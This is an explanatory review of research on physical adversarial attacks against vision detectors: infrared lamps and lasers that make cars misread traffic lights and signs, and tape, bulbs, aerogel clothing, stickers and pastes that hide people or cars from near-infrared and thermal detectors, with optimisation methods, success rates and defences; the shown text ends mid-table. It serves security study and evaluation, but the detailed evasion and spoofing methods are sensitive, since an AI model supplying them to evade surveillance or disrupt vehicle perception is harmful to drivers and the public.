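In the physical tests, Niu and colleagues photographed moving people from all sides. Without tape, the standard version of YOLOv5 detected them 98.36% of the time. The designed pattern had an average attack success rate of 87.93%, compared with 31.52% for all-white tape. The pattern's success rate was lowest at 3 metres (76.22%) and highest at 5 metres (96.36%), partly because the dark tape didn't look fully black up close. They infer that the attack suits surveillance cameras, which are usually some distance from the people they film, but they didn't report tests beyond 5 metres.

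The simulated results were much lower. The pattern with five fixed black parts reached 46.64% against the same standard detector. Automatic exposure may explain some of the difference, since bright tape can make a real camera darken the rest of the picture, but Niu and colleagues didn't test this.

They also trained a version of the detector on 13,000 near-infrared video frames, and simulated attacks on it succeeded over 93% of the time. They take this as evidence that training on such uniform images makes a detector fragile. The result is less clear than it seems, because random black and white patterns succeeded about 80% of the time and an all-black body about 76%. The training frames showed only 13 people, so the detector may simply have learned too narrow a range of human appearances.

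Niu and colleagues suggest training detectors on pictures of their patterns, or moving the lamps away from the lens so that the retroreflective tape no longer looks white. They tested neither defence. In their simulations, an all-black body fooled the standard detector only 0.72% of the time, so moving the lamps would probably protect that detector well. It would probably help the version trained on near-infrared frames much less, because an all-black body usually fooled that one.

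## Infrared laser light on traffic signs

A camera on a car is harder to attack with infrared light than one at an entry gate, because the car moves and often drives in daylight. The 2021 paper *I Can See the Light* describes lamps that shine directly into a car's cameras. Three years later, Sato and colleagues shone a laser at the traffic sign instead, so they didn't have to follow the car.

### Lamps pointed at the cameras

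*I Can See the Light*, by researchers mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, ran its tests mainly at night. Several of the tests used a Tesla Model 3 and judged the result by what appeared on the car's display.

In one test, researchers put infrared lamps inside a small model traffic light. The light looked switched off to people, but a Tesla displayed a red light from up to about 10 metres away. With the strongest lamp, the car also displayed a stop line. It didn't check whether the traffic light was a plausible size, although it identified the model as an obstacle when the model was mounted too low.

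The attack produced no false colour other than red, because the camera records infrared as magenta and the software treats magenta as red. An attacker can therefore choose to cause this error without any optimisation, but can't choose another colour. This isn't quite a targeted attack as defined for classifiers, because no existing sign changes its class. Still, it doesn't fit well with the claim by Zimmer and colleagues, who cite this paper as support, that all existing attacks work only when untargeted.

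Creating false objects took more effort because the Tesla combines the images from three forward cameras. The Maryland team blinded two of the cameras with one infrared source and used a drone to shine several lamps into the third. The display then showed a sedan, a truck and a pedestrian, although there was only one vehicle ahead. The researchers think the car mistook the lamps for another vehicle's rear lights, but that doesn't explain the pedestrian. They don't claim to have chosen which objects would appear.

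This attack needs constant aiming. The forward cameras sit in an area about 20 cm across, and the light has to reach the right ones while both vehicles vibrate and steer. If the beam is so wide that it blinds all three cameras, the car warns its driver, but no warning appeared when only two were blinded. Aiming gets harder as the car goes faster. A more distant attacker also needs a stronger lamp, and the light spreads further before it reaches the car.

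In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues list accurate aiming at a moving target as a limitation of the 2021 attack. This limitation applies to the false objects and the blinding, but not to the false traffic light, because its lamps stayed in one place.

The lamps were also fixed in place in the mapping test, which used a Lincoln MKZ fitted out for autonomous driving. A car in an indoor car park has no GPS signal, so it works out its position from camera images. Its software matches distinctive points between frames to calculate how the camera moved. The Maryland team placed 74 blinking infrared lamps around a car park. The software picked the lamps as distinctive points because they were bright, but they all looked alike, so it often matched one lamp with another. The calculated route broke into disconnected pieces, one of which led into the sky, and the car needed six interventions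 in about 0.27 miles.

The team also derived equations for blinking the lamps so that the calculated route would bend in a chosen direction. They report no experiment that tested these equations, so the mapping errors they produced were uncontrolled.

The Maryland team proposed defending against these attacks by checking whether each red light has a reflection. A visible red light leaves a glow on the road or a wall, whereas their camera recorded no glow from an infrared lamp. Their detector scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They explain the missing glow by claiming that most surfaces absorb infrared, but this is too general, since the clothes in Niu and colleagues' night-time pictures reflected it well. The Maryland team's lamp may have been too weak to leave a glow on the wall that the camera could record.

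### Why a laser spot stays compact

Sato and colleagues relied on such a reflection, using light from an infrared laser. An infrared lamp sends light in many directions, and its beam widens considerably even with a lens. A laser beam widens much more slowly because its waves are in step and travel almost in parallel.

The difference becomes large over the width of a road. After 25 metres, a beam that spreads by 10 degrees is more than 4 metres wide, while one that spreads by half a degree is about 22 cm wide. The wider beam covers about 400 times the area, so at the same power, each part of the sign receives about 1/400 as much light. It would also light the whole sign and its surroundings instead of leaving a spot.

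The surface of a traffic sign is rough enough to scatter the laser light in all directions. A camera can therefore detect the spot from many positions as the car approaches, and the attacker only has to aim at a stationary sign. In an indoor test, the spot lost at most 18% of its brightness when Sato and colleagues moved the camera 1.5 metres to the side.

Scattering also gives the spot a grainy texture called speckle. Waves from neighbouring bumps on the surface reinforce each other at some points and cancel out at others, so the camera records a random pattern of bright and dark specks.

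The Maryland team surveyed 200 people and found seven who could see infrared light above 780 nm, but none who could see it above 900 nm. Sato and colleagues mostly used a 780 nm laser, so an occasional passer-by might notice a faint spot. They also fooled their classifiers with a 980 nm laser, which nobody in that survey would have seen.

### Modelling the spot

To find a spot that works, the attacker needs to predict how the camera will record it. Sato and colleagues' slides show a photograph of a real spot next to two simulations, one made by blending a coloured disc into the picture and the other by ray tracing, a standard method in computer graphics. The classifier labelled the three pictures as a 70 km/h speed limit, a stop sign and a yield sign. Ray tracing doesn't reproduce the interference that causes speckle.

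Sato and colleagues used real photographs instead. They photographed the sign with and without the laser, averaged ten frames of each to reduce noise, and subtracted one from the other. The difference, T, is the amount by which the laser changes each pixel's red, green and blue values. They could then place the spot anywhere on a clean photograph x:

x′(p) = x(p) + T(p − b; D, P)

Here p is a pixel, b is the centre of the spot, D is its diameter and P is the laser's power. They also adjusted the colours, because the same light changes a red surface differently from a white one.

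Nobody can photograph a laser spot at every combination of size and power. Averaging photos of two spots doesn't produce a realistic one in between, because the specks fall in different places and partly cancel out. Sato and colleagues therefore used FILM, a neural network that makes slow-motion video from very similar photos by generating the frames between them while keeping the fine detail.

To check the model, they measured how often a real attack produced the same class as its simulation. This rate, which they call the simulation consistency rate, averaged 92.5% in the main indoor tests of their classifiers. A simpler method that interpolated each pixel separately averaged 70%. For one speed limit classifier, none of that method's predictions were right, although the attack fooled the classifier every time.

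### Searching for the best spot

The model leaves the attacker with four adjustable values: the spot's diameter, the laser's power and two coordinates for the centre. The search solves

minimise E[ fₛ(x′) ], averaged over simulated changes to the picture

where fₛ is the score of the true class. The simulated changes include noise, brightness, rotation and shear.

Sato and colleagues used a black-box method, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. It tries some settings, sorts them into better and worse ones, and estimates where each group tends to lie. It then tries new settings that resemble the better group much more than the worse one, and repeats. They say the search usually finds the best solution because there are only four values to optimize, but they give no proof.

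The term "black-box" understates how much the attacker must know. The attacker needs no access to the network's internals, but must know which recognition model the car uses and query it, or a similar one, for confidence scores. They also need a camera similar to the car's to photograph the laser spots.

The formula doesn't include a target class. Sato and colleagues say that they focus on untargeted attacks but don't explain why. They could have run the same search with a targeted loss to find out which classes a round spot can make the model predict, but they don't report trying this.

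### Indoor tests

Sato and colleagues tested real aluminium stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on both designs of traffic sign system, detectors that locate and classify signs themselves and detectors followed by a separate classifier. For the second design, they cropped the signs by hand and tested only the classifier. They trained their classifiers on German signs from the GTSRB dataset and American signs from the ARTS and LISA datasets.

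The optimised spot succeeded every time against all eight combinations of sign and model. It made the classifiers give a wrong class and usually stopped the detectors from reporting the sign (a hiding attack).

For comparison, randomly placed spots fooled the stop sign models in at most 20% of cases, so optimisation clearly mattered there. Against the speed limit models, random spots succeeded in 10%, 60%, 64% and 100% of cases. The model fooled every time was a detector trained on a worldwide collection of signs, and it was by far the weaker of the two speed limit detectors on normal pictures. Its failure under the optimised attack is therefore little evidence of whether optimisation helps.

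The classifier tests used two cameras made for cars, a webcam and a Raspberry Pi camera. The attack worked in 100% of cases for every combination except one, which had a 90% success rate. The wrong class was less predictable. For the speed limit sign, it never matched the class from the simulation in three of the eight combinations of camera and classifier. Sato and colleagues put this down to the colour of the laser spot, which varies with the sensor.

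Some of the attacks depended heavily on conditions. One stop sign attack, designed for a room at 100 lux, remained effective up to about 230 lux but became much less effective in brighter light. Another, designed to fool the detector YOLOv3 from 6 metres, worked every time at that distance but never at 4, 5 or 7 metres. Stop sign attacks also transferred poorly to other types of network, failing completely against two of the three that Sato and colleagues tried. The speed limit attacks worked in all these tests, probably in large part because a purple spot contrasts more with a white sign than with a red one.

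### Tests with a moving car

Sato and colleagues filmed outdoors from a car as it drove the last 12 metres towards the sign at 5, 8 or 13 km/h. They measured the share of video frames that the classifier got wrong. The laser spot covered 7% to 17% of the sign. These results are for one of the two car cameras at the highest speed. "As predicted" is the share of frames that the classifier assigned to the same wrong class as in the simulation.

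| Sign and training data | Night: wrong | Night: as predicted | Day: wrong | Day: as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ARTS | 100% | 100% | 91% | 75% |
| Stop sign, GTSRB | 85% | 85% | 80% | 40% |
| Speed limit, ARTS | 100% | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| Speed limit, LISA | 99% | 16% | 100% | 98% |

The lowest success rate in any driving test with this camera was 80%, for the stop sign during the day. Sato and colleagues give this figure elsewhere as 80.5%. With the other car camera, the rate was never below 89%.

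The 80% rate is the share of frames in which the classifier fails to recognise the sign, not the share of approaches in which the car would miss it. At 13 km/h, the last 12 metres take about 3.3 seconds, long enough for a camera recording 30 frames a second to take about 100 pictures. The classifier would still recognise the stop sign in about 20 of them. Whether the car stops then depends on how its software combines the frames, which Sato and colleagues didn't test. A faster car would record fewer frames over the same distance, but they couldn't drive faster at their test site.

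In the driving tests, they also placed the laser within 3 metres of the sign at night and within 1.5 metres by day. Their reported 25-metre range comes from tests without a moving car, on one speed limit sign and one classifier. With their lenses, the success rate fell to zero beyond that distance.

The daytime tests averaged 982 lux, which is very dim for daytime, since direct sunlight can reach 100,000 lux. Sato and colleagues concede that in strong sunshine the attack probably needs a laser from the most hazardous safety class, which they didn't test because of the danger. Kühr and colleagues criticise earlier infrared attacks for often needing high-power lasers. This criticism seems fair for sunny days, but less so for the tests indoors and at night.

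### Which wrong signs appeared

Sato and colleagues name only some of the wrong classes. In *WIP*, a preliminary version of the study, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) searched only for the spot's best position and kept its size and power fixed. In their example pictures, the classifier labeled a stop sign "bicycle crossing" and a speed limit sign "yield". In the full study, the classifiers misclassified most of the attacked speed limit signs as stop signs. Sato and colleagues suspect that the spot shares some features with a stop sign.

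If so, the camera and the shape of the spot determine the error more than the attacker does. The consequences for a driver also vary. A car may brake for no reason if it misreads a speed limit sign as a stop sign, or drive into a junction without stopping if it misreads a stop sign as a bicycle crossing sign.

The consistency rates give some idea of whether an attacker could choose which wrong class a classifier outputs, since that requires knowing beforehand which class a given spot produces. At night, the attack fooled one stop sign classifier and one speed limit classifier in every frame. The simulation always correctly predicted the resulting wrong class for the stop sign classifier, but never for the speed limit classifier. An attacker who relied on the simulation could therefore have aimed for a particular class with the stop sign classifier, provided some spot produces it, but not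 with the speed limit classifier.

Sato and colleagues' experiments don't establish Zimmer and colleagues' remark that laser attacks can't target specific classes, though it may be right. Even with low consistency, the real spot may have produced the same unexpected class in every frame, in which case an attacker could learn that class by testing on a real sign.

### Why PatchCleanser certified wrong answers

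The laser spot changes one limited area of the picture, like a sticker, so defences against stickers might also work against it. Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence that can certify some of its answers. A certificate is supposed to guarantee that no altered patch up to a given size, anywhere in the picture, could have changed the answer.

PatchCleanser masks parts of the picture and runs the classifier on the result. It uses enough mask positions that at least one mask completely hides any patch of the expected size. It then adds a second mask in each possible position. If the classifier gives the same answer for every pair of masks, PatchCleanser certifies that answer. The reasoning is that the classifier should be right whenever the patch is hidden, so an attacker can't make all the answers agree on a wrong class.

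PatchCleanser works only if the classifier can still recognise a clean picture with parts missing. A dog with a hidden ear still looks like a dog, but a "3" with its left side altered can look like an "8", so a 35 mph limit can be read as 85 mph. In one of Sato and colleagues' examples, the masks hid so much of the lettering on a stop sign that the classifier answered "yield" for all 36 pairs of masks. Because the answers agreed, PatchCleanser certified "yield".

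Sato and colleagues ran this test with simulated spots about 10 pixels wide and two mask settings, for 9-pixel and 12-pixel patches. The table shows the share of pictures for which PatchCleanser certified a wrong answer.

| Patch size assumed by the defence | Clean signs | Signs with a laser spot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 13% | 54% | 33.5% |
| 12 pixels | 29% | 71% | 50% |

The "at least 33.5%" in the abstract is therefore an average over clean and attacked signs. It also comes from the setting for patches smaller than the spot, where PatchCleanser's guarantee doesn't apply. The 12-pixel setting is a fairer test because its masks can cover the spot, but PatchCleanser did even worse there, certifying no correct answers even for clean signs.

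The defence also caused errors where the attack had failed. One stop sign classifier recognised every attacked sign without the defence and none with it. Training a classifier on partly covered signs might help, but such training can't recover a digit that a mask has hidden completely. A defender would also have to guess the size of the spot in advance, and an attacker can enlarge the spot without making it any more visible to people.

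### Detecting the grain of laser light

Sato and colleagues' own defence detects speckle. The software first selects the parts of the sign that match the false colours infrared produces in that camera, which were purplish at night and orange in brighter conditions. Within those parts, it keeps only the areas where brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel. If these areas make up more than 1% of the selected parts, the software reports an attack. Ordinary signs rarely trigger a detection because they consist mostly of large, even areas of colour.

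They tested this on 150 daytime and 150 night-time pictures from their outdoor tests, half of them with a laser spot. By day, it detected 96% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean signs. At night, it detected 92% and raised false alarms on 6.7%. The paper's list of contributions pairs the daytime detection rate with the night-time false alarm rate, and the slides give the daytime detection rate as 98%.

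Each set had only 75 clean pictures, so the false-alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.7% represent two and five pictures. Even if these rates are accurate, they are high for a car that passes hundreds of signs a day, nearly all of them clean. At the night-time rate, the detector would wrongly flag about seven of every 100 clean signs, even if it checked each one only once. It could still be useful if the car responded to a flagged sign only by comparing it with a map or checking it again from closer up.

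The test covered only one camera, whose false colours Sato and colleagues had measured beforehand. They didn't report detection results for spots bright enough to saturate most of the pixels they covered, although such spots fooled all the classifiers. These spots might escape detection, since neighbouring pixels at maximum brightness show no grain. The detection method also works only if the attacker uses a laser. Zimmer and colleagues' projected film and Kühr and colleagues' rotating display use ordinary infrared lamps, which don't produce this kind of grain.

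## Small bulbs and insulating clothing against thermal person detectors

A thermal camera doesn't record near-infrared light, so an attacker has to change the heat radiation that reaches the camera from a person or object. Xiaopei Zhu and others at Tsinghua University did this with light bulbs, heated clothing, insulating clothing and aluminium film. In every study, they wanted the detector to miss a person or a car, so they didn't need it to predict a particular wrong class.

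### A board covered in bulbs

*Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes what the researchers believe was the first physical attack on a thermal person detector. The attacker holds a board in front of the upper body. The researchers attacked YOLOv3, a detector designed for colour photos, after retraining it on thermal street scenes published by the camera maker FLIR.

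The researchers first let an optimiser set every pixel of a square patch, as others had done for printed patches in visible light. The patch worked well in simulation but looked like fine grey noise. A printer can reproduce such noise in ink, but it can't be reproduced in heat because heat spreads between neighbouring points.

A small bulb makes a simpler shape, a spot that is hottest in the middle and cools evenly in all directions. Zhu and colleagues took a thermal picture of one bulb, read off the temperatures along several lines through its centre, and found that a bell curve fitted all of them well. They could therefore describe the whole spot with one formula:

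g(x, y) = s · exp( −[(x − p_x)² + (y − p_y)²] / 2σ² )

Here (p_x, p_y) is the centre of the spot, s is its peak height and σ is its width. The simulated board is a uniform background plus the sum of all the spots. The camera corrected its temperature readings for distance, so a spot kept the same brightness when the camera moved further away.

The infrared cap from 2018 used the same kind of curve, but its wearer could also vary the size and brightness of each spot. For the bulbs, the measurement fixed both, so the optimiser could adjust only the two coordinates of each bulb. A board with 22 bulbs therefore has 44 adjustable values, which Zhu and colleagues say is nearly a thousand times fewer than the pixel patch has.

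For each candidate box, YOLOv3 outputs a position, a score for each class and an objectness score, which rates how likely the box is to contain any object at all. The attack lowers the objectness score:

minimise (1/N) · Σᵢ E[ highest objectness score in picture i ] + λ · L_tv

The sum runs over N training pictures of people, and E averages over simulated changes in rotation, position, noise, brightness and contrast. L_tv adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the pattern smooth, and λ sets the weight of this term. The formula contains no class score. The optimiser had white-box access and used the gradient to move the spots.

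Zhu and colleagues averaged over many people when they optimised the bulb pattern, so one arrangement had to work for all of them, and they then filmed several people holding the board. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls the board "instance-specific", a label that doesn't fit because it means an attacker must optimise the attack again for each person or scene. The paper gives the same label to the later insulating clothing from Zhu's group and presents its own cooling patches as the first universal attack.

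### What the blank board shows

Zhu and colleagues measured success by the fall in average precision (AP). Lowering a detector's confidence threshold makes it find more people but also report more boxes with nobody in them. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and AP averages it over the whole range from finding almost nobody to finding everyone. If a detector finds at most 65 of 100 people and reports no false boxes, even at its lowest threshold, its AP is 65%.

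In simulation, the 22-spot pattern lowered AP by 64.12%, compared with 74.57% for the pixel patch. Extra bulbs helped less and less, with 9 spots lowering AP by 46.02% and 36 spots by 66.88%. A blank patch of the same size lowered AP by 29.69%, and a patch of random noise by 25.05%.

For the physical test, volunteers walked the same path three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board and once with nothing. Zhu and colleagues recorded 20 videos, half of them outdoors, at distances of 3 to 15 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. There were 1,853 frames for each condition. The bulb board lowered AP by 34.48% and the blank board by 14.91%.

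The blank board serves as a control because any board hides part of the body. Covering the chest with cardboard accounts for well over a third of the 34.48%, and the bulbs added the rest, about 20 percentage points. Even with the bulbs, the detector must still have found the person in many frames.

The blank board can't show whether the positions of the bulbs mattered. Testing that would require a board with the same bulbs in random places, and Zhu and colleagues report no such test. Their simulated noise patch is a poor substitute because it contains no warm spots. The group included a better control in its next heated design, clothing with flexible carbon-fibre heaters. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding from infrared detectors in real world with adversarial clothes*, found that the optimised clothing lowered AP by 43.95% in physical tests, compared with 19.21% for randomly placed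 heaters. Position therefore mattered a lot for the heaters, and probably for the bulbs too.

A larger simulated patch worked much better. Doubling its width and height lowered AP by 95.42%. But a patch that size covers four times as much of the person, and Zhu and colleagues don't report the result for a blank patch of the same size.

The pattern's effect also depended on the detector. In simulation, the arrangement designed for YOLOv3 lowered the AP of two other detectors, Cascade R-CNN and RetinaNet, by only 11.60% and 25.86%. Zhu and colleagues then optimised a new arrangement in an ensemble attack on three detectors. A physical board with this arrangement lowered the AP of the same two detectors by 21.67% and 25.17%. This comparison did not include a blank board, so the cardboard may again account for part of the drop.

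In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) object that the bulbs add heat to the scene. A guard watching the thermal image would see a cluster of bright dots, even if the software reported nothing.

### Clothing with a repeated pattern

Zhu, Hu and colleagues replaced heat with insulation in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022). Their clothing carries pieces of aerogel, which look dark to a thermal camera and need no battery.

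An attacker using insulation can choose where the dark areas go but has very little control over how dark they are. Wei and colleagues, who also used aerogel, found that all the covered areas had almost the same grey value. Because of this limit, Zhu, Hu and colleagues designed a grid of black and white squares that resembles a QR code, with aerogel on the black squares and bare cloth on the white ones.

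The clothing was meant to work from several angles, which a board held at the chest can't do. A tailor cuts the flat cloth into pieces and sews them together, the wearer moves, and the camera may be in front, behind or to one side, so the designer can't know beforehand which part of the pattern the camera will record.

Their solution was to design one small tile and repeat it across the cloth. If B is a tile of n by n squares, the square in row i and column j of the cloth is

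P(i, j) = B(i mod n, j mod n)

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Any window of n by n squares, wherever it falls on the cloth, then contains every square of the tile exactly once, though in shifted order. Take a single row with the tile 1 0 0 1. Repeated, it reads 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1, and a window that starts at the third square contains 0 1 1 0. These are the same four values, starting from a different point.

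Shifting the pattern can still spoil the effect, because a detector may respond differently to 0 1 1 0 than to 1 0 0 1. Zhu, Hu and colleagues therefore cropped the repeated pattern at random places during the search and bent it as cloth bends on a body. The optimiser searched for a tile that lowered the detector's average score over these crops and folds. A camera at the wearer's side sees a different crop from a camera in front, but the search already included crops of that kind.

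In physical tests against YOLOv3, the clothing lowered AP as follows:

| Clothing | Fall in AP |
|---|---|
| Optimised pattern | 64.6% |
| Random pattern of the same kind | 28.3% |
| Full insulation | 22.8% |
| Ordinary clothing | 4.0% |

These controls are much more informative than the single blank board. Insulating material has some effect by itself, and a random pattern works only slightly better than complete coverage. Optimising the pattern adds another 36 percentage points.

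### Why full insulation works less well

Full insulation hides most of the body's warmth from a thermal camera, but the clothing still has the outline of a person. Against a warmer wall or street, it appears as a dark figure, usually with a warm face above it. A detector trained on people in many kinds of clothing has probably learned to recognise such outlines. Zhu, Hu and colleagues also point out that a breathing person always gives off some heat.

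The pattern adds edges inside the outline, where a torso normally looks fairly even. The random pattern did not do much better than full insulation, so the edges have to lie where they disturb the detector most. Similarly, with near-infrared cameras, clothing covered entirely in white tape hid people far less often than clothing with an optimised pattern of white and dark tape.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues returned to this question in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), using a coat with separate square patches of aerogel instead of a grid. In simulation, they optimised the coat with different numbers of patches and measured how often the detector missed the wearer.

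| Number of patches | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 22.38% | 50.32% | 72.18% | 86.38% | 85.25% | 83.73% |

Zhu and colleagues take the decline after 36 patches as consistent with the weak effect of full insulation. The support is weak, because the rate fell by less than three points, but larger patches provide better evidence. When they doubled the width of all 36 patches, which quadruples the area of insulation, the rate fell to 78.12%. The optimiser couldn't leave out any patches, so they probably covered some of the gaps that the pattern needed.

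### Aluminium stickers on cars

Cars are harder to model than people because their temperature is less even, with a hot engine at one end. In two earlier attacks, Wei and colleagues hid small model cars, but only when the camera was level with the car and within about 30 degrees to the left or right. Zhu, Liu and colleagues ran the code from both attacks for *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) and found that each attack needed a new pattern for every picture. They wanted one set of stickers that would hide a real car from every side and from above.

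Their stickers don't insulate. They are aluminium film, which has an emissivity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the surface of a car. The film takes on the temperature of the metal underneath but emits much less of its own radiation. It also reflects most of the heat radiation that arrives from its surroundings, so the camera receives roughly

ε · T⁴ + (1 − ε) · T_s⁴

multiplied by a constant, where ε is the emissivity, T is the temperature of the surface and T_s that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. For a bonnet at 320 K in surroundings at 298 K, the film sends the camera about 18% less radiation than the bare surface, and the sticker looks dark. If the car cools to the temperature of its surroundings, the difference disappears.

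Zhu and colleagues built a computer model of a Mercedes A200L and covered it with thermal photos of the real car with its engine running. They searched for the shapes and positions of five stickers. The optimiser deforms a three-dimensional shape and uses its shadow as a sticker's outline. This avoids the rules that earlier methods needed to stop an outline from crossing itself or breaking into pieces. As with the bulbs, minimising the loss lowers the objectness score, here averaged over many viewpoints. Extra terms in the loss keep the shapes smooth enough to cut out.

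The attack targeted Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them. In simulation, the detector missed the car with the optimised stickers 96.31% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also adapted the two earlier methods to their car model, but these succeeded only 14.97% and 20.06% of the time, about as often as randomly shaped stickers (18.26%).

They suggest that the earlier methods did badly because their rules about shape left fewer patterns to search. Zimmer and colleagues explain the lack of targeted attacks in much the same way. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, since both earlier methods were also designed for single pictures and a narrow range of angles. It also measures how often a car stays hidden and involves no target class.

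The physical test used two cars of the same model, one black and one white, in open and underground car parks on a sunny day at about 25°C. Zhu and colleagues took 3,688 thermal pictures from 30 videos.

| Car | Missed, engine running | Missed, engine off for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised stickers | 91.49% | 88.42% |
| Random stickers | 6.21% | 5.72% |
| No stickers | 0.66% | 1.86% |

The gap between optimised and random stickers is by far the largest in this line of research. The small drop with the engine off fits the formula, though a car in the sun would still have been warmer than its surroundings. An underground car park the next morning would have been a harder test.

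The tests on real cars provide little evidence about views from above, because the camera was only 1 to 2 metres off the ground. The evidence for steeper angles comes from simulation and from a heated 1:24 model on a turntable, where the stickers succeeded 84.86% of the time. The detector also missed the model 19.08% of the time without stickers, so the model was already easier to hide. The simulation only covered distances up to 8 metres, which is very close for a car on a road.

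The stickers also hid the simulated car from six other detectors without redesign, in 73.35% to 95.80% of cases. Five standard defences made little difference, and the attack still succeeded at least 88.83% of the time.

### Clothing planned on a body model

The group used the car study's method of planning a pattern on a three-dimensional object to design the aerogel coat, which it published in August 2026. Zhu and colleagues write that their 2022 clothing differed a lot from its flat simulation, looked strange with the insulation on the outside, and took seven people 15 days to make. The new coat looks ordinary and has the patches on the inside, where they still cool the outer surface enough for a thermal camera to record the pattern.

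The design starts with separate computer models of a person and a coat, both covered with real thermal photos. The coat has four sets of photos, taken indoors and outdoors by day and by night, because the same cloth looks different to a thermal camera at different times. Each patch has three adjustable values, two coordinates and an orientation, so the 36 patches have 108. The optimiser turns the dressed figure through a full circle, pastes it into street scenes and lowers

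L = (highest objectness score among boxes that overlap the figure enough) + λ · L_dist

The overlap condition stops the optimiser from working on other people in the background. L_dist rewards patches that lie further apart, up to a limit. This reduces overlaps, which would be awkward to sew, and also seems to help the attack. In simulation, the success rate was 72.66% without L_dist and 86.38% with it.

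For the physical test, eight volunteers turned on the spot in front of a thermal camera at 3, 5 or 7 metres. Zhu and colleagues took 6,000 frames from 100 videos, a third of them for each kind of coat. They ran the frames through YOLOv9, a much newer detector than the one they had attacked with the bulbs.

| Coat | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patches | 80.11% | 76.85% |
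| Randomly placed patches | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |

These rates can't be compared directly with the AP figures for the earlier clothing because they depend on a single threshold. Zhu and colleagues counted a wearer as missed when no sufficiently overlapping box scored at least 0.7. A surveillance operator could detect more wearers by choosing a lower threshold, but would also get more false alarms. In simulation, the optimised coat remained much more effective than the random one at every threshold they tried.

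At 5 metres, the coat worked more than 77% of the time from every angle tested, though slightly less often from the side, where there is less room for patches. It worked from 3 to 8 metres away. Beyond that, where a security camera across a car park would often be, the success rate dropped quickly as the patches shrank in the picture.

Posture affected the success rate more than the viewing angle did. The rate was 81.06% when the wearer stood with arms hanging down, but it fell to 60.79% with crossed arms because they covered the patches on the chest. It was 56.19% when the wearer sat with crossed arms. The optimisation did not include these poses because the body model stands with its arms down.

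Hot weather limits the attack because the aerogel's surface gets nearly as warm as the body above about 30°C, and the dark squares fade. In cooler conditions, the success rate fell only from 83.17% to 77.83% over five hours of wear.

The coat was made for YOLOv9 alone and transferred less well than the car stickers. It hid wearers from the closely related YOLOv8 in 50.11% of physical cases and from DINO, a detector of a different design, in 18.55%. A second coat, optimised against three detectors together, raised these rates to 68.33% and 57.29%. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses would therefore do better with the second coat, but could not rely on it.

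Zhu and colleagues also tested nine defences in simulation. Adversarial training, which adds pictures of the attack to the detector's training data, worked best, lowering the attack's success rate from 86.38% to 75.10%. They used one attack picture for every nine clean ones, because a larger share lowered the detector's AP on clean pictures by more than 10%. Training with randomly placed dark patches did nearly as well, lowering the success rate by 9.18 percentage points without knowledge of the attacker's pattern. They tested the defences only against the existing pattern, so an attacker who redesigned the coat against a defended detector might succeed more often.

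## Heat patches with optimised shapes and positions

The aerogel patches in Zhu and colleagues' coat were all squares, and the optimiser could only move and turn them. Other researchers let the optimiser change the patches' shape as well. They had little else to vary, because warming paste, cooling paste and insulation each appear at only one brightness in a thermal image. All of them wanted to hide a person or a car from a detector, and none tried to make it report a particular wrong class.

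### Blocks of warming and cooling paste

*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used pastes that a person can wear under clothing. A thermal camera records warming paste as a plain light block and cooling paste as a plain dark one.

Wei and colleagues list five attributes of an adversarial patch: size, shape, position, structure and texture. Researchers who print patches for ordinary cameras usually choose the first three by hand and optimise the structure and texture. A plain block has almost no structure or texture, so Wei and colleagues optimised its size, shape and position instead.

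Each block is modelled as a three-by-three grid of small squares. The optimiser switches each square on or off, so five filled squares can form a plus sign, for example. This allows 511 non-empty shapes and rules out jagged ones that would be hard to make from paste. All the blocks on a person share one shape, but each has its own two coordinates. A layout with seven blocks therefore has 9 + 14 = 23 adjustable values, compared with 90,000 pixels in a 300-by-300 patch.

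The search minimises

L = objectness score + λ · (growth in area), with area = m · l² · n / 9

Here m is the number of blocks, l is the side of the large square, n is the number of filled small squares and λ is a weight. The second term penalises changes that enlarge the blocks and is zero for changes that shrink them.

### How a particle swarm searches

The small squares are either on or off, which makes it hard to compute a useful gradient. Wei and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the detector's scores and so works in a black-box setting. Each particle is one candidate layout, and its velocity is the amount by which its values will change in the next step. The search runs as follows:

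1. The program creates 100 particles with random values.
2. It adds each layout to thermal pictures of people and computes the loss from the detector's output.
3. It stores the best layout that each particle has found so far, and the best that any particle has found.
4. It updates every velocity, moves the particles and goes back to step 2.

Hu and Shi (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Curves*, used the same method for a different pattern and give the update in step 4 as

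v_new = ω·v + c₁r₁·(own best − x) + c₂r₂·(swarm's best − x)

x_new = x + v_new

The first term keeps a particle moving in its current direction, the second pulls it towards its own best layout, and the third pulls it towards the swarm's best. Hu and Shi set the three weights to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose one coordinate of a block is 40 and its velocity is 2, while the particle's own best value is 50 and the swarm's best is 30. The new velocity is 0.9·2 + 0.8·10 − 0.7·10 = 2.8, so the coordinate moves to 42.8. These opposing pulls make the particle explore the region between the two best values.

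### What the search added

Wei and colleagues attacked YOLOv5 after retraining it on FLIR's thermal street scenes. On edited test pictures, four dark blocks, each 12% of the person's height on a side, lowered the detector's AP from 94.8% to 43.0%. The detector missed 40.4% of the people it had found before.

They also tried blocks in random places, with and without overlaps. The table gives the attack success rate for three of their 42 combinations of block number and size.

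| Blocks, and side as share of height | Random | Random, no overlap | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
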